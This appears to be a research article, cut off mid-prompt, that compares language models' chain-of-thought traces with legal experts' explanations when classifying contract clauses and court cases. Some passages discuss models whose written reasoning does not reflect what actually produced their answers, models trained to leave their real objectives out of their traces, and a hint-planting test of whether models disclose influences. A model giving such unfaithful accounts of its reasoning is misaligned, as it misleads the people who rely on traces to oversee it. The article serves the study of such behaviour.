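# Comparing language models' chain-of-thought and metacognitive reasoning with expert explanations in legal classification

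## What a written line of reasoning can and cannot show

Legal classification means assigning a legal text one or more labels from a fixed set. The text may be a contract clause, with labels such as "fair" and "unfair", or the facts of a court case, labeled by whether the court found a violation of a particular right. Lawyers do this by hand. Researchers have long trained software to do it, and a large language model can now do it from a written instruction alone.

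A language model can also write out reasons for its label. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks for intermediate steps before the answer. Metacognitive prompting, a longer variant, adds stages in which the model critiques itself and states its confidence. Developers train reasoning models to write such steps at length without being asked. We call the resulting text a *trace*. A trace looks like an explanation of the label, but whether it is one depends on whether it gives the reasons a lawyer would give and whether those reasons affected the label. Readers easily confuse these two questions.

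### One clause and two explanations

Take an invented clause from an online platform's terms of service, in a contract with a consumer living in Europe:

> Any dispute shall be settled by binding arbitration in San Francisco, at the arbitrator's discretion.

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge. The European Union's law on arbitration clauses in consumer contracts is *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), available on EUR-Lex. Article 3 makes a term unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that "may be regarded as unfair", including terms that force consumers to take disputes exclusively to arbitration "not covered by legal provisions". The list is only indicative, so a lawyer still has to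 apply the Article 3 test and consider the rest of the contract.

Real contracts contain clauses much like this one. Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018), in *CLAUDETTE*, marked up the terms of service of 50 online platforms. Under their guidelines an arbitration clause is clearly unfair if it places the arbitration outside the consumer's state of residence, or if it lets the arbitrator decide by discretion and not by law. The San Francisco clause does both. Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2020), in *Memory networks for consumer protection*, doubled the collection to 100 contracts and wrote down the legal experts' reasons as short standard sentences, eight of them for arbitration. An expert explanation of the label "unfair" in that style might run:

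> The consumer must use arbitration and cannot go to court. The arbitration takes place outside the consumer's country. The arbitrator may decide by discretion instead of law. The consumer had no chance to negotiate this, and it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment.

And here is the sort of trace a language model might write for the same clause:

> The clause makes arbitration binding, so the consumer loses access to a court. A European consumer would have to pursue a claim in San Francisco. Nothing obliges the arbitrator to apply the law. This tilts the contract heavily against the consumer. Label: unfair.

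A lawyer would find little to correct in this reasoning, but reading it doesn't show whether the model answered "unfair" because of the foreign location and the arbitrator's discretion, or would have given the same answer to anything containing the word "arbitration".

The guidelines of Lippi and colleagues treat fully optional arbitration as clearly fair, but their 50 contracts contained no example of it, so all 44 arbitration clauses were marked as at least potentially unfair. Software trained on such a collection can separate fair clauses from unfair ones by topic, without using what they say about location or discretion. Simple word-counting also did well on the collection as a whole. A set of classifiers using single words, word pairs and parts of speech scored 0.784 on F1 (a measure that combines missed clauses and false alarms, with a maximum of 1), against 0.739 for a system that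 compared the grammatical structure of sentences. These results show that a shortcut exists, but testing is needed to find out whether a present-day language model uses it.

### Four properties that come apart

*Label accuracy* is how often the model's label matches the expert's. *Agreement* is how much the reasons in a trace overlap with those in the expert's explanation. Researchers usually take the terms *plausibility* and *faithfulness* from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing a human judge finds an explanation, regardless of how the model produced the label. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process behind the model's output. For a trace, this means the extent to which it reports what determined the label. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because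 every explanation simplifies and will therefore be inaccurate for some input.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness further, into four requirements. Each step should make a difference, so replacing it with its opposite should change the answer. The conclusion should depend on the steps, and the trace should include every factor that was critical to the answer. Finally, the reasoning should be sound, meaning that it meets proper standards such as legal constraints. Soundness fits poorly with the other three. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strictly necessary, since a model can itself reason badly, yet they call all four requirements jointly necessary. For legal work, it seems cleaner to leave soundness out of faithfulness and check the law in a trace against the expert's explanation.

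A *post-hoc rationalisation* is reasoning written to support an answer that was reached without it. *JPO* (2026), a study of criminal judgment prediction, gave a teacher model both the case and the correct judgment, and asked it for explanations that a second model could learn from. Without further constraints, the teacher worked backward from that judgment. We know the answer came first in this experiment because the researchers supplied it, but with an ordinary trace, nobody knows whether the model settled on its answer before writing the reasoning.

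Accuracy is the weakest evidence of a model's reasons. *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations* (2021) tested small language models with access to a memory of expert reasons. Two versions correctly classified the clause "You agree to resolve all disputes with us through arbitration" as unfair, but one selected exactly the expert's reason while the other barely used the memory. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studied decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal. A model that learned only from 200 three-word phrases that leak the outcome had an F1 score of 56.07 out of 100, not far below the 62.27 of a model that learned from the full text. But masking those phrases lowered the full-text model's score by less than two points, so it could also use other information in the text.

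A trace can also faithfully report the reasoning that led to a wrong label. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), a study of French court decisions, examined 66 passages in which the researchers' software wrongly detected the application of a legal rule. In 37 of them, the passage contained the statute's language but the court had not applied the rule. Often a party's claim or a contract clause merely echoed the wording. A trace reading "the passage uses the words of the article, so the court applied it" would faithfully describe that mistake.

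Plausibility and agreement with the expert are easy to confuse, but a trace can have one without the other. If the trace for the San Francisco clause argued that arbitrators favour companies that hire them repeatedly, many readers would find it plausible, but the expert gave no such reason. A trace that read only "No court. Foreign location. No law." would match the expert's main points but fail to persuade most consumers.

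There is some evidence from real cases that an explanation can be faithful to a model's prediction without agreeing with expert reasoning. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then extracted the fragments of each case file that drove the prediction. Their best method scored 0.78 on a measure of how much the prediction suffers when the fragments are removed, compared with 0.45 for a random baseline. A legal expert read the method's fragments for ten cases and judged that in seven of them the fragments neither supported a finding of violation nor sufficed for one. Some of the extracted text was incoherent, such as "stated that, based". The expert reviewed only ten cases, and the fragments were excerpts from the input rather than written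 reasoning, but the result makes it hard to assume that the text driving a classifier's prediction will look like a reason to a lawyer.

The table crosses agreement with faithfulness for the San Francisco clause. In all four cells the model gives the correct label, "unfair".

| | The trace reports what determined the label | The trace does not report what determined the label |
|---|---|---|
| **The reasons match the expert's** | The trace cites compulsory arbitration, the San Francisco location and the arbitrator's discretion. The model relied on them: if the clause instead offers optional arbitration in the consumer's own country, under its law, the model answers "fair". | The trace cites the same three reasons. The word "arbitration" alone produced the label, and the model answers "unfair" to the optional, local version as well. |
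| **The reasons do not match the expert's** | The trace reads "clauses that mention arbitration are usually unfair", and that association did produce the label. | The trace objects that the clause sets no deadline for a decision. The word "arbitration" produced the label. |

The top right cell is the most worrying. A reviewing lawyer would stop at either trace in the bottom row, but the trace in the top right cell matches the textbook, so the lawyer relaxes. The fault shows up later, on a clause that merely offers arbitration as an option, where the model gives the wrong label and quite possibly a fluent justification. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and they suggest that this "may be the worst-case scenario". *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*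 (2026) makes the same point about legal texts, that an unfaithful explanation can project principled reasoning while concealing biased or arbitrary patterns. The harm is easier to see if the model relies on a party's nationality instead of the word "arbitration".

Experts cannot distinguish the top left cell from the top right by reading the trace. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who cannot see how the model works can report only how convincing they find the explanation. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, because these bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done. A high agreement score is therefore evidence about the text of the trace, but it does not show how the model arrived at the label.

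The expert explanation may be a rationalisation as well. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) revisits an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which 31 US federal judges each decided a simulated war crimes appeal. Some read about a remorseful defendant and others about one who had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The difference was legally irrelevant, but judges were an estimated 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the defendant who had ridiculed the tribunal. Their written reasons never mentioned sympathy. An expert explanation is therefore best treated as a standard of good legal justification, which may not record how the expert decided.

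Barez and colleagues think it is fair to demand faithfulness from a model. In critical domains, people can check human testimony against documents and other direct evidence, and developers can train a model, even inadvertently, to leave its real objectives out of the text. They add that the legal and moral limits on inspecting human minds do not apply to a model's internals. A more practical reason is that a researcher can run the same model on the same clause with one word changed, as often as necessary, which is impossible with a judge.

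### Why the text and the computation can differ

A language model converts its input into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and transforms them through many layers to produce a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The hidden states contain far more information than the chosen token. Barez and colleagues stress that much of the model's computation runs in parallel, while a line of prose can follow at most one path through it. Their evidence comes mostly from smaller models, though they expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones.

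Barez and colleagues cite a simple example from arithmetic, an analysis of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. One component of the model handled something like "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", while others worked on the calculation alongside it. But when researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

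That description presumably came from the many texts that explain addition in those terms. Law has even more written justifications, in judgments, textbooks and commentaries, and a model trained to continue such writing learns what tends to follow the words "the clause is unfair because". As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, a system that learns to explain from human-written explanations learns to give plausible explanations, which may not be faithful. The reasons against the San Francisco clause are standard, so a model could give them without weighing the clause.

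Yet the written steps are not mere decoration either, because the model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, including its own. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, express this as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text so far, $M$ is the model, and $\oplus$ means appending the new token. They compare the model to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can add one word before each reset. Everything the person knows about earlier progress is on the board. In the same way, once a trace contains the sentence "Nothing obliges the arbitrator to apply the law", the label that follows can depend on it.

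The board may still explain very little. The person can do several calculations mentally and write down only the result, or use a private shorthand that an observer misreads. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term is calculated from all the earlier ones. A program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute the next term, 42, but that list doesn't explain the calculation.

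Levy and colleagues conclude without qualification that the text of a trace is not a faithful explanation. That is stronger than the evidence allows. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in questions for 12 openly downloadable reasoning models and found that, when a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Barez and colleagues recommend judging faithfulness task by task, because a model may need its written steps to reach the answer on hard problems. By that reasoning, a model is unlikely to need a trace to classify the San Francisco clause, which is short and familiar. It could plausibly reach "unfair" before writing any steps. It would probably depend more on the written steps in a case that involves several statutes and a disputed chronology.

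### Two questions and the people who need answers

Whether a trace gives the same reasons as a legal expert is a separate question from whether those reasons determined the label. Answering the first question requires a set of expert explanations and a method of matching reasons. To answer the second, researchers must change the written steps, or the facts and law they cite, and check whether the label changes. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), for example, alters the legal authority that a trace names.

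*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model that writes plausible reasons should be credited with generating rationales, but not with explaining a decision until there is further evidence. Even without that evidence, an annotator who wants a draft justification to check and edit can use a trace that agrees with expert practice, because the annotator makes the decision and answers for the reasons. But a lawyer who reviews thousands of machine labels cannot reread every clause and uses the traces to decide which labels to trust, so a trace unconnected to its label is worse than no trace.

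Many researchers assume that a model's chain-of-thought is a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought by the claims they made, and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Three of the 13 papers on law and finance did so, but that sample is too small to estimate a rate for the field.

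## Choosing the legal task and the expert explanations

To measure agreement, a researcher needs legal texts that come with both a label and an expert's reasons for it. Many legal datasets have only the label. When a dataset includes reasons, they come from lawyers who wrote them for the dataset, lawyers who highlighted passages, a textbook author, or the court that decided the case. These experts had different readers in mind, and each left out things a model's reasoning trace may well include.

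### Reasons that lawyers wrote for a dataset

The CLAUDETTE project's consumer contracts have the most standardized expert explanations. *Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts through memory networks* (Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues, 2021) describes how four legal experts analysed the project's 100 contracts over eighteen months. The experts found clearly or potentially unfair clauses in 2,346 of 21,063 sentences. In five categories, they linked each of these clauses to one or more standard reasons, called *rationales*. They dropped three other categories, where almost every clause had the same rationale.

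| Category | Unfair clauses | Rationales | One rationale, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | 629 | 18 | The provider is not liable for lost data |
| Unilateral termination | 420 | 28 | The clause gives no grounds for termination |
| Unilateral changes | 344 | 7 | Consumers must check the terms for updates themselves |
| Content removal | 216 | 17 | The provider may remove content without notice |
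| Arbitration | 106 | 8 | The arbitration takes place outside the consumer's country |

(The study counts 19 rationales for liability, but its list includes loss of data twice.)

One clause can have several rationales. The website Academia.edu reserved the right to end its service "at any time and without prior notice". The experts linked that clause to two rationales, one for the lack of grounds and one for the lack of notice. They linked seven to a clause from the file-storage company Box that excludes liability for nearly every kind of damage.

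The experts wrote these rationales to train software and to help consumers understand why a clause might be unfair. Most only describe what the clause does. None of the liability rationales mentions the significant imbalance that European law requires, so none explains why "the provider is not liable for lost data" is unfair. A trace that explains the imbalance would give a good legal reason that matches nothing on the list. The list also contains only reasons for unfairness, so it offers nothing to compare with a trace that gives reasons for "fair".

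Ruggeri and colleagues used the rationales as the memory of a small neural network. The network represents the clause as a vector $q$ (a list of numbers) and each rationale as a vector $m_i$. It computes a similarity score $s$ between them, squeezes the score into a weight between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma$, and adds up the weighted rationales:

$$w_i = \sigma(s(q, m_i)), \qquad c = \sum_i w_i m_i$$

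It then joins $c$ to $q$ and classifies the result. The rationales with high weights serve as the explanation. In one version, training also penalised the network unless a rationale that the experts had chosen, $m_+$, outweighed one that they had not, $m_-$, by at least 0.5:

$$\max\left(0,\; 0.5 - \sigma(s(q, m_+)) + \sigma(s(q, m_-))\right)$$

This version reached an F1 of 0.526 on arbitration clauses, compared with 0.361 for the best system without rationales. In the other categories the gain was 0.03 at most, and on unilateral changes the network did slightly worse than an older word-based classifier.

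The explanations are harder to judge. On arbitration clauses where the network used its memory, its top rationale was one of the experts' choices 74% of the time, but always giving the most common arbitration rationale would be right for 70% of the clauses. For liability, the corresponding figures were 32% and 68%. The comparison is rough, because the network used its memory on only 55% of the unfair arbitration clauses and 17% of the liability clauses, while the constant answer covers all of them. Still, a language model could agree with these experts quite often by giving one stock reason per category, so any agreement score on this collection should be compared with that baseline.

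### A textbook author's analysis

Joseph Glannon, a law professor at Suffolk University, wrote *The Glannon Guide To Civil Procedure* for American law students. It contains multiple-choice questions and explains why their answers are right or wrong. *The Legal Argument Reasoning Task in Civil Procedure* (Bongard, Held and Habernal, 2022) turned the 2018 edition into 918 pairs, each with a question and a proposed answer that a model must label correct or incorrect. A version with 848 pairs became Task 5 of SemEval-2024, a competition for language-processing systems.

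In one question, Yasuda sues Boyle, who lives in Idaho, in an Oregon state court. Boyle moves the case to federal court and then objects that a court in Oregon has no power over her. One proposed answer is that her objection will fail because federal courts have broader power than state courts. Glannon explains that this is wrong because, in such a case, the federal court has power over a defendant only if the state's courts would, and he cites the federal rule. His explanation is much closer to a lawyer's full reasoning than a CLAUDETTE rationale is.

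The correct answer is that Boyle has not waived her objection by moving the case. Glannon's paragraph on this answer does little more than repeat it. His reason, that moving a case only changes which court hears the objection, appears in his discussion of a wrong answer. Bongard and colleagues split his discussion by hand to give each answer its own paragraph, so anyone who scores traces against the split version will miss this reason. The dataset also keeps the complete discussion, which is the better reference.

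A more serious difficulty is that models normally receive each question with an introduction to the topic, also written by Glannon. The introduction to Boyle's case already contains both of the reasons above, so a model could produce a trace that matches the expert explanation perfectly by copying them. A researcher can withhold the introduction, which makes the task harder, or count separately the reasons that a model could have copied.

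The competition's test set lacks Glannon's discussions, so a comparison of reasons has to use the training and development data. In *Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5*, Chlapanis, Androutsopoulos and Galanis (2024) moved 101 training examples into their development set for this purpose. They trained a small model to explain its answers. Two legal experts compared 16 of its explanations for correct labels with Glannon's and found that eight matched, but 16 explanations are too few to estimate a match rate.

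Chlapanis and colleagues found Glannon's text too detailed and informal to train on directly, so they had GPT-3.5 condense it. That may be reasonable for training, but it would be a mistake for a test, because the "expert" explanation would then be partly a language model's. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses 175 questions with expert answers from the same book to evaluate models' reasoning.

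### Highlighted passages and court judgments

Lawyers can also mark the parts of a text that matter. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The specialists predicted whether the court would find a violation of each article of the European Convention that the applicant had invoked, and highlighted the words that supported each prediction. The cases averaged 2,764 words, of which one specialist highlighted an average of 485 for each article and the other 373.

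Software can easily score highlights, but a highlight gives only part of an expert's reason. A lawyer who marks a sentence saying that the applicant spent nine months in an overcrowded cell may be pointing to the length of the detention or to the conditions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that two experts can mark the same words for different reasons, and that a highlight does not show how the fact leads to the label. They suggest that free-text explanations might be better. The lawyers in the study by Namazov and colleagues instead rated passages that software had extracted.

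A court's judgment contains full legal reasoning, so researchers don't have to pay annotators to write it. Judges write it for the parties, higher courts and lawyers with similar cases. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) uses 30 freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Models received the facts and the relevant law, and the court's own assessment served as the expert reference. In these assessments, the court asks in a standard order whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference was lawful and had a legitimate aim, and whether it was proportionate. This fixed order makes it easier to match the steps in a model's reasoning trace to those in the judgment. The LEGIT and MSLR datasets also take their reference reasoning from court documents.

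The input needs as much care as the reference. Court registrars write the statement of facts in a Strasbourg judgment, and Xu and colleagues point out that it reflects the registrars' own framing. A model that reads it starts with facts that have already been selected, and selecting them is a good part of a lawyer's work. Sometimes the input also reveals the label. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a study of benchmarks built from court registries, found a Dutch task in which all documents of one type came from the Procurator General and all those of the other type came from a court. A model could get the label from the name of the office, whatever reasoning appeared in its trace.

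### What a legal explanation leaves out

In a judgment, a judge justifies a decision and need not report how they reached it. Legal theorists distinguish between *discovery* and *justification*, terms from the philosophy of science that Richard Wasserstrom applied to courts in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). Discovery is whatever led the judge to the result, which may include a hunch or sympathy for one side, while justification is the set of reasons that make the result legally acceptable. A judge can reach an answer by instinct and still justify it well, and a higher court reviews the justification rather than how the judge reached the answer.

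Judges who tried to report how they reached a decision might also get it wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their own choices. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain such choices with a plausible theory about why someone would make them.

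Applying a statute is very different from choosing stockings, and a lawyer who works through a legal test on paper may know quite well which step decided the result. But two other sources also suggest that an expert's explanation may not show how the decision was made. In the war crimes appeal experiment, judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy. *Deep Learning for Detecting and Explaining Unfairness in Consumer Contracts* (Lagioia, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2019), a pilot for the CLAUDETTE rationales, notes that analysts usually rely on trained intuition to recognise unfairness, and can then explain the intuition with rules and precedents.

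Experts also omit premises that seem obvious to them. In the explanation of the San Francisco clause in the previous section, the expert notes that the arbitration takes place abroad, but not that travelling there costs more than most consumer claims are worth. A language model may include that premise even though lawyers already know it.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how often legal conclusions depend on something unstated. They used ContractNLI, a dataset of 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a contract passage with a statement, and the label says whether the passage supports the statement (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The original labels follow ordinary legal interpretation. Wang and colleagues relabelled part of the data by strict logic. A passage $P$ entails a statement $H$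 only if

$$P \land \neg H \text{ is unsatisfiable,}$$

which means that $P$ cannot be true while $H$ is false. It contradicts $H$ only if the two cannot both be true. Everything else is neutral.

Under these definitions, 71 examples went from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral, while 18 went the other way. The study reports relabelling 400 examples, but its label totals add up to 500, so the 89 conclusions that failed the strict test make up between 18% and 22% of the examples. In one example, the passage allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it, and the statement is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose not stated in the agreement. A lawyer might well accept the statement, but it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

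Some of the new labels are very strict. One passage covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", and Wang and colleagues labelled as neutral the statement that confidential information may include what someone says aloud. Most lawyers would surely count speech as a way of disclosing something. The two annotators themselves agreed on 81% of examples, and they mostly disagreed over whether a statement was entailed or neutral. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.627. (Kappa corrects for chance: 0 is the agreement that guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.)

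The study compares labels and contains no written explanations, so it shows only how often a premise is missing. If an expert skips a premise that the trace includes, a simple count will score that premise as an extra, unmatched reason, even though the trace's reasoning is more complete. It would help to ask experts for a separate list of the premises they took for granted. A scorer could then accept these premises in a trace without requiring them.

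### The second expert as a ceiling

Lawyers disagree about labels even after a lot of training. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023) had four upper-year law students label paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions. The label was "formal" if the court applied rules mechanically, "grand" if it weighed social, political and economic consequences, and "none" if it did neither. Each week the students discussed the paragraphs they disagreed on and revised their instructions. Agreement improved when they started using a chart that broke the decision into simpler questions. Even so, they reached only 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two people.

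Agreement about reasons can be much lower. The two human rights specialists in the study by Xu and colleagues had an average kappa of 0.24 for the words they highlighted, with a range of −0.03 to 0.56 across individual articles. The figures of 0.63 and 0.24 are not closely comparable, because the tasks differ and matching individual words is a severe test. Some of the disagreement came from a vague question. Article 6 of the Convention, on fair trials, has many parts, and the specialists did not know which part the applicant had invoked. Their average kappa was 0.15 on Article 6 and 0.26 on the other articles. More precise instructions might fix that problem, but they won't remove disagreement about what the law requires.

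Experts may also differ only in how finely they divide their reasons. In the pilot by Lagioia and colleagues, two legal experts independently listed reasons why a limitation of liability can be unfair. One wrote five broad reasons and the other wrote sixteen narrow ones. Two of the broad reasons and seven of the narrow ones apply to one long clause from the dating service Badoo. The two broad reasons concern blanket phrases and damage from viruses or lost data. On a generous reading, they cover four of the seven narrow ones, a score of 57%.

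A trace that covered the same four reasons would also score 57%. If we had only the narrow list, we would conclude that the model had missed nearly half of the expert's reasoning, even though it did as well as another lawyer. A second explanation is necessary because agreement between two experts shows what score to expect from a competent person, and so gives the trace's score a ceiling.

Xu and colleagues trained several older language models to predict violations, computed which words had most influenced each prediction, and compared these words with the specialists' highlights. Kappa was about 0.12 with one specialist and between 0.09 and 0.10 with the other. The specialists' kappa with each other was only 0.24, so the models reached roughly 40% to 50% of the agreement between experts. That is still poor, but better than the models' scores suggest when compared with the maximum of 1.

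The second expert has to work independently, because someone who reads the first explanation will tend to approve of it, and someone who knows the official label may argue for it without believing it. For that reason, Xu and colleagues had their specialists make their own predictions. The second explanation should also concern the same cases, because agreement varied so widely between cases that an average from other cases could be badly off. Dissenting judges' separate opinions are readily available, but they aren't independent because those judges deliberated with the majority.

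"Ceiling" is slightly misleading because a model can agree with each of two lawyers more than they agree with each other, for example by giving the common reasons and avoiding the idiosyncratic ones. Such a score means the trace is conventional, which may or may not make it better than either lawyer's explanation.

### Cases the model may already know

Most large language models were probably trained on court decisions and textbooks. If the training data included a judgment and many commentaries on it, the model's trace may repeat the court's reasons from memory. The agreement score would then be high, but it would be little evidence of how the model handles a new case.

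High accuracy doesn't show whether a model has recalled a case from its training data. Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025), in *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases*, classified 8,419 decisions by topic. Their best accuracy was 0.824 with 15 topics and 0.624 with 279. Despite the title, they did not test whether the models had seen the decisions before. Supreme Court cases are among the most discussed legal texts, so these results could come from careful reading, recall, or both.

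*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) used a more direct check on CaseHOLD, a dataset in which a model reads a passage that cites an earlier case and picks that case's holding (the legal point it decided) from five options. A language model replaced all the case names and citations with invented ones and left the legal content unchanged. If the original answers had depended on recognising the case, accuracy should fall.

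*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) applied this check to newer models and added the reverse test, in which the model is given only the citation. In that test, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74.4% of the time and a specialised model called pplx-decider 71.2%, compared with 20% for guessing, so these models have learned a great deal of case law. But pplx-decider hardly needed that knowledge when it was given the full passage, since replacing the names with invented ones lowered its score only from 90.1% to 89.4%.

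That is reassuring about labels but much less so about traces, because a model might work out the right holding from the passage and still write reasons it remembers from the judgment. To check for this, a researcher would have to run the test with invented names and see whether the agreement score falls. Changing names may not be enough, since unusual facts alone can identify a famous case.

The other common approach is to use decisions published after the model's training data ends, which the model cannot have memorised. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, two models whose training had ended before 2025 lost 2.4 and 2.1 percentage points on that year's decisions. Seven other models lost between 0.3 and 3.0 points, so there was little sign of memorisation. By contrast, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* found in early experiments that models did memorise cases, especially well-known ones,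 and switched to recent decisions. How well known the cases were may explain the difference, because most decisions in a court registry attract no commentary.

*LP-Eval* (2026), a dataset of legal statements that models generated from decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, includes both well-established and recent decisions so that researchers can compare the two. This design would suit traces well, but the next model may have trained on the decisions that are recent now. Writing new cases is a longer-lasting solution. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) did this for tax law, after testing whether models could pick out the original wording of an existing dataset from among close paraphrases.

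### Criteria for choosing a dataset

The most important requirement is that experts explain every label in words, including "fair" or "no violation". At least a sample of cases should have a second, independent explanation. The input should contain neither the label nor the expert's reasons. The model should not have seen the case before, or the researcher should be able to disguise it. Short texts also help, because changing one fact is much easier in a clause than in a judgment whose facts depend on one another.

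| | CLAUDETTE rationales | Glannon's textbook | Highlights by two specialists | Strasbourg judgments on free expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Form of the reasons** | Fixed sentences | Prose for students | Marked words only | Full legal prose |
| **Reasons for both labels** | No, only for unfairness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Second explanation** | Only in the pilot, for liability | No | Yes | No |
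| **Main risk in the input** | One stock reason matches many clauses | The introduction contains the reasons | Registrars selected the facts | Registrars selected the facts |
| **Risk of memorisation** | High: public since 2021 | High: a popular book | High: cases from 2019–2022 | Lower, until newer models appear |
| **Ease of changing one fact** | High | Fairly high | Low | Low |

None of the four meets all the requirements. For a study of both agreement and faithfulness, consumer contract clauses are probably the best starting point, because they are short and the law is fairly settled. However, the existing rationales are too thin to be the only reference. A researcher could write new clauses modelled on the CLAUDETTE ones, including fair versions such as optional arbitration in the consumer's own country, and ask two lawyers to label and explain them independently. The instructions should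 set the level of detail, for instance by asking for the relevant words of the clause, the legal rule and the step that connects them. The existing rationales would still be useful for checking whether both lawyers missed a reason.

Court judgments are the better choice for studying how models reason about long and disputed facts. A researcher who uses them should pick decisions made after the model was trained and pay a lawyer to explain at least some of them without seeing the court's reasons.

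## Eliciting the reasoning with chain-of-thought and metacognitive prompts

Once two lawyers have explained a clause, the researcher needs a reasoning trace from the model to compare with their explanations. The prompt's wording affects which reasons the model writes down and whether it states the label before or after them. The order matters for faithfulness because text that follows the label cannot have influenced it.

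### Prompts for one clause

Each prompt below begins with the same text:

> The clause below comes from an online platform's terms of service. The user is a consumer who lives in the European Union. Decide whether the clause is fair or unfair to the consumer under Council Directive 93/13/EEC.
>
> Clause: "Any dispute shall be settled by binding arbitration in San Francisco, at the arbitrator's discretion."

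The prompt has to name the law that applies. Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection* that American law generally tolerates compulsory arbitration and distant courts. A model that assumed American law could therefore reasonably answer "fair" for clauses that impose them.

The simplest ending is for a label alone:

> Reply with one line and nothing else: "FINAL LABEL: fair" or "FINAL LABEL: unfair".

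This leaves no reasons on record, but it gives a baseline for judging whether the other prompts change the label. For a label followed by an explanation, the ending is:

> On the first line, write "FINAL LABEL: fair" or "FINAL LABEL: unfair". Then explain the label in at most 150 words.

Chain-of-thought reverses the order:

> Think step by step and number your steps. Do not state a label until the end. On the last line, write "FINAL LABEL: fair" or "FINAL LABEL: unfair".

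Many researchers just add "Let's think step by step", which leaves the model free to announce the label in its first sentence.

Law students learn to write in a more fixed order, known as IRAC, for issue, rule, application and conclusion:

> Write four short paragraphs. Issue: state the legal question that the clause raises. Rule: state the legal test. Application: apply each part of the test to the words of the clause. Conclusion: write "FINAL LABEL: fair" or "FINAL LABEL: unfair".

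In *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, Jiang and Yang (2023) tested a similar form, the syllogism, in which the law is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise and the judgment is the conclusion. They gave a GPT-3 model 800 Chinese criminal cases and had it name the crime. It was right in 64.5% of cases when asked only for the judgment, 58.8% when asked to think step by step, and 68.5% when prompted with the syllogism.

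The step-by-step traces mostly retold the facts and rarely mentioned the law. In one theft case, the model listed the thief's surrender to the police as a step and then found him guilty of "theft and surrender". With the syllogism, the model kept to facts that mattered under the law it had stated, though it sometimes got the law wrong. In one robbery case, it reached the right conclusion but cited Article 266 of the criminal code instead of Article 263.

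GPT-3's accuracy is weak evidence about current models, but the form of a prompt still affects the reasons they write. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, GPT-5.4 gave more comprehensive reasoning when experts wrote the prompt, but its predictions were no more accurate. This complicates any comparison with experts, because a model that has to fill in a paragraph headed "Rule" will state a rule. The headings may therefore raise its agreement score without changing how it reaches its label.

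### The five metacognitive stages

Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, which they revised in 2024, introduced a prompt modelled on how people check their own thinking. The model first interprets the text and makes a preliminary judgement. It then criticises that judgement, confirms a decision and explains it, and finally states its confidence. All five instructions go into a single prompt. None of the templates they print is for a legal task, but an adapted version for the arbitration clause could end:

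> Follow these steps in order.
>
> 1. Explain what the clause means.
> 2. Make a preliminary judgement. Write "PROVISIONAL LABEL: fair" or "PROVISIONAL LABEL: unfair".
> 3. Critically assess your preliminary judgement. If you are unsure about it, reassess it.
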